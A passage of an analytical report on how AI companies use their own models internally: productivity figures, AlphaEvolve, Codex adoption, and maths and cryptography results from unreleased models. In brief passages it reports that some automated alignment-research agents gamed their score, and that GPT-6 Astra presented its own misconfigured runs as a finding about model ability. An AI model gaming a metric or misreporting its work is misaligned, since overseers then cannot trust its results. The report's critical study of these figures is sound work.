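The most important thing Google left out is how many internal problems AlphaEvolve failed on. In mathematics, Google reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20 percent. For its own infrastructure, Google described four successes but didn't say how many attempts they took. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in a review that nobody outside Google could yet use or study the system. Outsiders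 therefore couldn't work out the failure rate themselves.

### Readable code and Gemini's own training

With AlphaEvolve, the Gemini models finished their work before the result went into production, whereas a company whose staff use a chatbot relies on the model's answers each time. Borg needed no language model to apply its new scheduling rule, and engineers could read the rule, test it and remove it. Bad suggestions from the Gemini models during the search would not harm a data centre as long as the tests caught them.

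Google wanted code that its engineers could read and debug. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science work, said in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that reinforcement learning might schedule jobs better, but a neural network would then decide which job goes where, and engineers wouldn't know how to debug it if something broke. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve's rule also outperformed the reinforcement learning alternative, so Google didn't have to give up performance for readable code.

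The attention code was harder to read than the Borg rule. AlphaEvolve was editing a format that compilers generate and that developers normally use only for debugging, so a person can't check it at a glance.

Gemini models helped find the tiling rule, which makes later Gemini models cheaper to train. Those models can then power a better AlphaEvolve, which might find further savings. Novikov and colleagues called the gains so far "moderate" and said that each cycle took months.

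A 1 percent saving in training time is a weak form of self-improvement. Google can finish a training run slightly sooner or train slightly longer, but the saving doesn't make the next model noticeably better at finding improvements. If this kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5 percent. A much stronger loop would need many such savings, or a change that made the models themselves more capable. For the latter, the white paper suggests training the next base models to reproduce what current models achieve with AlphaEvolve's help, but it presents this as a natural next step, not as something Google had already done.

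### What happened after the announcement?

The 2025 announcement also reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method for such matrices, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. This result is separate from the training speed-up, which AlphaEvolve achieved by changing only how Gemini's kernel divided up its work. Google published the 48-multiplication method in full, so any mathematician could check it, whereas nobody outside the company could check the 0.7 percent figure.

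In October 2025, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) gave more detail about internal use in *Magellan*, slides for a talk to developers of the open-source compiler LLVM. They had used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule for when the compiler should copy a function's code into the places that call it, which affects the size of the finished program. After a day and a half, the search had produced a rule that did 5.23 percent better than the human-written one on an internal search application and had 143 lines of code instead of 2,115.

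The results for speed were weaker. In two experiments, AlphaEvolve started well behind the existing hand-written rules and ended 0.2 and 0.15 percent short of them. The slides describe these results as on par with human work and say that how well the method can ultimately perform is an open question. They also present it as an advantage that engineers can add the generated code to the compiler "as if manually-written".

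By May 2026, Google described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure that had "graduated from pilot testing", which suggests that the early uses were closer to trials. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that chip designers now used it regularly on the next generation of TPUs. It had also found, in two days, better rules for what to keep in a cache, where earlier human efforts had taken months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut write amplification (the extra data written to storage for each request) by 20 percent.

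The same post credits AlphaEvolve with insights that made software nearly 9 percent smaller. This is probably the compiler work, because the October slides give an average reduction of 8.79 percent across more than ten production applications. The slides also give a reduction of 8.52 percent for a neural network of the kind Google had already deployed for the same job. If the post is describing the same work, most of that 9 percent was available before AlphaEvolve, whose main contribution was to replace a neural network with code that people can read.

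Google was slower to let outsiders use the tool. It planned early access for selected academics in May 2025 and introduced a private preview for businesses that December (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). It opened the tool to all cloud customers in July 2026, at least two years after the scheduling rule went into production. Customers supply a starting program and run the scoring function wherever they like, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. Google chose which customers to quote, so these successes, like its own, are reported without the total number of attempts.

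AlphaEvolve's general method also works outside Google, which makes Google's account of its own results more believable. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up paper on AlphaEvolve's mathematics, lists three open-source systems that appeared after the announcement: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) built on OpenEvolve to improve results on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

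It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. Novikov and colleagues tested this on two mathematical problems by giving the model the same starting program every time, and the results were significantly worse. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods can compete. If so, much of the improvement comes from the language models and scoring functions, and a developer with a strong model and good tests of its own systems could make similar gains with a much simpler tool. The open-source work can't show whether Google saved 0.7 percent of its computing or 1 percent of Gemini's training time, because only Google has the workloads needed to measure either.

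## How much of developers' own work do their models do?

Google could express AlphaEvolve's main success as a saving in computing power because it already measured how much its data centres used. Companies have no comparable measure of engineers' and researchers' work, so they publish figures they can count, such as how many employees use a coding agent or how much code it writes, and ask staff how much more they get done.

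Most of the detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI's staff and its customers use Codex, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) adds figures by department. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) covers the company's own engineers and researchers, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives newer figures.

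| Date | Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic | 50% gain | Productivity, as 132 staff estimated it |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 67% more | Pull requests merged per engineer per day after engineers adopted Claude Code |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 92% | Technical staff who used Codex |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | About 70% more | Pull requests that engineers merged |
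| March 2026 | Anthropic | About 4 times | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as 130 research staff estimated it |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly 98% | Employees who used Codex |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | 99.8% | Codex's share of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT |

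### Codex at OpenAI

The number of employees who use an agent doesn't measure how much they rely on it. Roughly 40 percent of OpenAI's staff used Codex in August 2025, according to The Next Web. But until then, the average employee generated less than 10 percent of their output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. The 92 percent figure that OpenAI gave in October covered only technical staff, so it excluded the lawyers and recruiters who adopted Codex last.

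By June 2026, nearly 98 percent of all staff were using Codex. Johnston and colleagues calculated this as a share of staff who had used either product in the previous 28 days, and counted anyone who had used Codex at least once in that time.

The 99.8 percent figure mostly reflects heavy users. Suppose one engineer generates 990,000 tokens, all with Codex, and a colleague generates 10,000, half with Codex and half with ChatGPT. Codex then accounts for 99.5 percent of their combined tokens, although the average of their two shares is only 75 percent. OpenAI also reports the average of its employees' individual shares, which was more than 85 percent. Of the three measures, this average best shows how far a typical employee has switched from ChatGPT to Codex.

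Output tokens don't measure how much work Codex does, because an agent also generates text as it reads files, runs commands and revises its plan. Moving a task from ChatGPT to Codex can therefore multiply the tokens even if the result is the same. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's output tokens grew 56-fold and the median legal employee's 13-fold, but OpenAI doesn't suggest that its legal staff did 13 times as much legal work.

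The number of agents people run at once is better evidence that their way of working has changed. In one week of June 2026, 89.3 percent of Codex users at OpenAI ran more than one at some point, compared with 32.6 percent of users at business customers. At OpenAI, 28.6 percent ran five or more at some point. The median employee, though, had Codex working for only 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, a total that counts each simultaneous agent's hours separately.

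OpenAI also pushed staff to adopt Codex, though more gently than a usage target would. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens was close to zero in January 2026 and about 20 percent in early April, then jumped to 75 percent within a month. Johnston and colleagues note that this period coincided with an internal effort to adopt Codex, including training sessions and regular feedback. They don't separate the effect of that effort from those of better models and new features, so the jump is weak evidence that employees would have switched unprompted.

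### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about whether AI made them more productive, and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August. The best models available at the time of the survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 percent. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. Some respondents may have taken that phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look.

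The two results are consistent if Claude mostly does parts of a job while an engineer directs and checks the work. Interviewees gave Claude tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to verify, and kept the design decisions for themselves. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some interviewees worried that relying on Claude would weaken the skills they needed to check its work.

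The transcripts support the claim that staff were handing over longer stretches of work. Between February and August, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while people stepped in 4.1 times per transcript, down from 6.2. These counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they come from a sample, so they can't show whether staff did more work overall.

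Anthropic treats the 67 percent rise in merged pull requests as rough confirmation of the 50 percent estimate. However, staff also estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16 percent of all their work, would not have happened without Claude. This extra work included data dashboards, additional documentation and small repairs that nobody had thought worth the time. These jobs also produce pull requests, but they are probably worth less than the work engineers would have done anyway. Engineers can also split one change into several pull requests when an agent writes them. OpenAI's 70 percent rise has the same weaknesses.

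The survey probably attracted enthusiasts. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post in the company's Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly. The survey also wasn't anonymous, so employees were telling their employer how useful they found its main product. Anthropic cites research by METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them on code they knew well. Some Anthropic staff reported that tasks took longer with Claude, generally because they had to debug and clean up its code.

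### Anthropic's 2026 figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Amodei had earlier put the share at about 90 percent. In January, Cherny, also of Anthropic, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

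These numbers needn't conflict. Cherny was describing one engineer's work, and a company-wide figure depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives the example of single-use scripts and commands. Few engineers at an AI company would still write these by hand, so including them raises the AI share. A count of merged code mostly leaves them out.

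Redwood Research objects more broadly that nobody knows how to convert the share of code a model writes into a gain in speed. An engineer who explained every line to a model before the model wrote it could have 100 percent of their code written by the model and save no time.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer has a similar problem. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company also gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. The first makes more sense, since output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb.

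In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI, on projects they would have been working on regardless. This question was better than the earlier study's because it excluded the dashboards and small repairs that had complicated that study. The median answer was about four times as much output, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

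Even with a discount, four times is far above the 50 percent gain of the previous August. The samples and questions differed, but loyalty to the employer presumably inflated both results, so better models are a more likely reason for the difference than loyalty.

Some of the most striking examples are the hardest to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic offers it as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so the company gained a more reliable product rather than saving four years of someone's time.

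### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers have mostly given single numbers, in speeches or to investors. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 his figure was well over 30 percent. That month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated that software had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. Mark Zuckerberg, on stage with him, gave no current figure for Meta but predicted that AI would do perhaps half of its development within a year.

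All of these statements were made before coding agents were widely used, so the shares are probably much higher now. The shares are also hard to compare with Anthropic's 80 percent, because AI-written code includes both accepted autocomplete suggestions, where the engineer has usually decided what the line should do, and merged pull requests from agents, where the engineer may have described only the goal.

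### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. A coding agent makes that part five times faster, so it takes 3.2 hours. Meetings, design and review still take 24 hours, so the engineer finishes the week's work in 27.2 hours. If the engineer spends the time saved on the same mix of work, total output rises to 40/27.2, or about 1.47, times what it was.

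In general, when a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, total output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. Even if coding took no time, the engineer in the example would get only 1.67 times as much done. A fourfold gain requires AI to speed up at least three-quarters of the job. So if Anthropic's researchers were right about their fourfold gain, Mythos Preview must have helped with much more than writing code. The researchers may instead have been thinking mainly of the tasks where it helped most.

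The usual measures would give very different results for this engineer's week. Adoption would be 100 percent, and so would the AI-written share of code if the agent wrote all of it. Merged pull requests would rise by about 47 percent if each still needed as much design and review as before, and by more if the engineer spent the spare hours on small fixes. All of these figures would be accurate, but only the 47 percent would be close to the change in useful output.

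Research speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments take time and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from the fourfold productivity gain that its technical staff reported and estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, those estimates imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

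In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed these up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first reported, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

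### The sellers' interest in the figures

The Next Web objected to the Codex paper because the company selling Codex was also measuring its success. Four of the paper's six authors work at OpenAI, and the other two are business school academics who took part as paid contractors. Outsiders can't inspect the usage logs behind the paper.

OpenAI is unlikely to have made up its numbers, because thousands of employees could contradict them. The greater risk is that, from many possible measures, it chose to publish the ones that rose fastest. The Codex paper has detailed figures on adoption, tokens and running time, but it doesn't estimate how much more OpenAI's staff achieved or compare any benefit with the cost of running the agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring".

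Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low numbers. *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic published it while calling for the option of a verifiable global pause, as The Decoder reported, and a large number strengthens the case for a pause. A large number would have been awkward in the system card, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Both documents give much the same fourfold estimate, probably from the same survey, but *When AI builds itself* leads with an eightfold rise in code, while the system card concludes that progress was less than twice as fast.

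### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Standard tests can't easily show how much these models contribute. In a report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work.

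In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements based on what Epoch expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

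Meeting 65 percent of the requirements doesn't save 65 percent of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher would have had to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which might take longer than doing the job from the start.

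Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, a big improvement on Fable 5.1 if the two rounds of testing are comparable. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

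Epoch's results can be reconciled with the staff surveys because the two measured different things. Epoch asked whether a model could finish a job to a professional standard, while Anthropic's staff estimated how much more they produced with a model that they could direct and correct. A model could fail all of Epoch's tasks and still multiply an engineer's output, as long as the engineer could find its mistakes easily. This is often possible with code, because automatic tests catch many errors. The models in the October round also did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement.

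The test is also biased against the models. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing most of what remains. The sample is also small and comes from one organisation, whose employees set the standard.

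Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is directly relevant to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Code succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged those sessions. It had to consider whether the employee had needed to correct the agent, which limits the room for bias but doesn't remove it, since an employee may not notice every mistake.

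## What research do developers do with models they have not released?

Epoch AI could test only the models it had access to, but developers also do research with models that no outsider can use. Some of this work goes into building the next model, and the public usually learns of it from a few sentences in a launch post. Other results have been much more visible, including a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

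### Models that help build models

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The early versions presumably helped with later stages of training, since they couldn't fix the training that had already produced them.

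These are mostly an operations engineer's jobs, although OpenAI's phrase makes the model sound like its own designer. APH Networks' *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*, a repost of a PC Mag article, adds that the model suggested improvements and fixes but wasn't the main development tool. In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did in each turn of a session. The model wrote simple rules for classifying users' replies, ran them over the session logs and produced a report. The researcher had chosen the question, and nothing in the example suggests that the model decided what to change based on the report. OpenAI wrote that its team was "blown away" by how much Codex sped up its own development, but that statement doesn't measure the speedup.

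Anthropic has published an experiment in which its models did something closer to research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it described giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in AI safety: how can a weak model train a stronger one without dragging it down to the weak model's level? The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's researchers chose the problem, built the test environment, gave each agent a different starting direction and defined the score:

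share of gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If *w* is 60 percent and *c* is 90 percent, a strong model with an *s* of 75 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent a week on known methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97 percent. However, when Anthropic used the agents' best method to train Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the score, for example by ignoring the teacher and choosing whichever answer was most common.

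These agents did far more of the thinking than GPT-5.3-Codex did at OpenAI, yet Opus 4.6 was already on public sale, and an outside group could have run much the same experiment. The fact that a model is unreleased is therefore weak evidence of how ambitious the research with it is.

### Mathematics

A proof is unusually good evidence about an unreleased model, because outsiders can check it without using the model.

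In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked Claude's paper and wrote a short version for experts, and Claude also produced a proof that a computer could verify.

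On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. According to the company's account in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and on 1 September they set their new model to work on the others. They used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the "millions of dollars".

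The agents worked autonomously but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of 88 hours for the effort. OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra, its new public model, to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The Lean code proves the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof OpenAI published with it is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the two proofs don't correspond. Mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof will have to check it themselves.

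OpenAI published several hundred more results from an internal model on 6 October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the number as 372, while Torres gives 377, perhaps because OpenAI has since revised the collection. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study before putting the papers and Lean proofs in a public repository. People did much less here than in the Navier–Stokes work. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

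Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he also drafted a prose version with Claude but chose not to publish it because it ran past 250,000 pages.

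Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. The volunteers behind Lean's mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). But when Maier wrote, three days after the release, nobody could explain the argument from start to finish, not even Alpöge. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Rubinstein works at the University of Waterloo, so he was presumably using public models to make sense of an unreleased model's proof.

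Google DeepMind's best-known result of this kind came from an internal version of Gemini 4, which the public could already use in some form. On 2 December the company posted two papers in number theory. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the work to a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

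Anthropic also used an internal Claude model to find the origin of the "seed" numbers that widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography depend on. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds, without explanation, for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had picked them to create a backdoor. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

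Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. People had therefore already posed the puzzle, and anyone can easily check the answer by running a generator and comparing its output with the published seeds.

### Who did the work?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Alpöge is unusually specific about how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and that he found the right full-scale version of that problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

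His main example concerns Stepanov's older proof of a version of the hypothesis in a different setting. That proof relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates this repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length *X* over the primes, the chain is about √*X* long. Maier credits Claude with the whole idea, but Alpöge writes only that the toy problem "led us to examine" such chains and that Claude suggested the length.

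Alpöge also listed the steps towards the proof by date. According to Mowshowitz, the list starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI announced that day and ends on 16 November. Anthropic's unreleased model therefore seems to have built on the published output of OpenAI's model.

The Navier–Stokes proof set off a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related problems. He alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the method the two of them were using. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI has said that rumours of a solved problem prompted its effort, but it could have heard such rumours without knowing the method. Whether it knew the method matters for judging the model as well as the company, because a hint about which approach works could greatly reduce the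 searching that 10,000 agents have to do.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint in biology. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

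One possible explanation is that the team's conversations with Claude reached Anthropic's scientists or the model's training data. Anthropic rejected both in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), saying that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Two groups searching similar databases could also find the same system independently.

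Other biologists can study the enzymes, whose function was still unknown in early October, but they can't learn from them who decided where the agents should look. The full instructions to the agents, with dates, would be much better evidence of that. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes proof. Its Lean code shows that the theorem holds, but not how the agents came to try the approach that worked.

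### How far ahead are the internal models?

These announcements do show a gap between internal and public models. OpenAI described the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" when Astra, its best public model, had been out for only a few days. Mills's sources, many of whom doubt that such models can be released safely, describe the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more powerful than the public ones.

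The size of the gap is another matter, partly because the companies can spend so much computing power on one problem. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century's worth for a single agent. Suppose a public model had a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving some problem in one attempt. Over 10,000 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be

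1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

A model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but with only one attempt, would have a 0.2 percent chance of solving the problem. Anyone who knew only which model had solved it would mistake the weaker model for the stronger one. OpenAI's agents may well have shared their progress, so this arithmetic doesn't describe what they did. But it shows why a famous result is poor evidence of a model's ability unless we also know how many attempts the model had.

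Expert guidance causes the same difficulty. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded in November. In between, Alpöge put in a lot of expert work with it and OpenAI published a useful result. Anthropic may also have moved to a stronger model, since "research version" could describe more than one. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

As with AlphaEvolve, the number of failed attempts matters. OpenAI had its model try several Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. Its 372 results would be stronger evidence of the model's ability if they came from 400 attempts than from 40,000. Anthropic's August post is an exception because it reported the failed attempt on the main problem as well as the success on a smaller one.

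OpenAI's October results come closest to a fair comparison, because a single prompt leaves little room for expert guidance. To measure the gap, someone would still have to give a public model the same prompts and computing budget, and the public model might do better than expected. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had itself resolved, or made "substantial progress" on, decades-old problems in fields including coding theory and group theory.

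An "internal version" may not be a more capable model than the public one. Google DeepMind's internal Gemini 4 could have been trained differently, or it could be much the same model with better tools and a longer time limit.

### Findings the companies held back

Even harmless results may need a company's approval before staff announce them. On the Sunday before he released his proof, Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei to ask about making it public, according to *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Torres notes that a constraint Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership affected the timing. The announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut, and Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation for that timing. The delay lasted only days.

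Publishing a cryptographic weakness can help attackers, but Anthropic was still fairly open about such work in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

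On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they won't publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

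The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. The government was less consistent in two notices from 2 December, which The Rupture Brief compares in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint notice from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The notices could both be right if the attacks are expensive, or if they mainly endanger information that must stay secret for many years. Outsiders can't check because the companies haven't named an affected algorithm.

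The companies' changes to their own systems suggest that they take the weaknesses seriously. They had planned to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

Restricting access to the findings also does little good if an employee can ask the same model to find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by promising more safeguards on both their internal and commercial models, to stop them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This constrains research, because staff often prefer to work with versions that have fewer safeguards. The companies didn't say which employees would be exempt, though presumably some must be for the testing to continue.

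Secrecy may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third with a similar model could probably do the same. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a government request to pause the work and leave any further research to a small team coordinating with the NSA. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the companies are right, defenders need to know how much time they have, which is harder to judge because the companies withheld the discovery dates. Without those dates, the public also cannot tell how long staff had been using models capable of such work.

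## How long do major models stay inside before release?

Developers publish a release date for almost every model but hardly ever say when staff began using it. Claude Mythos Preview is the main exception, because Anthropic disclosed that its employees got the first version on 24 February 2026. For other models, outsiders have to count from the month training ended or from the first public sign that staff had the model. The resulting intervals range from a few weeks to about a year.

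### GPT-4 and the first Claude

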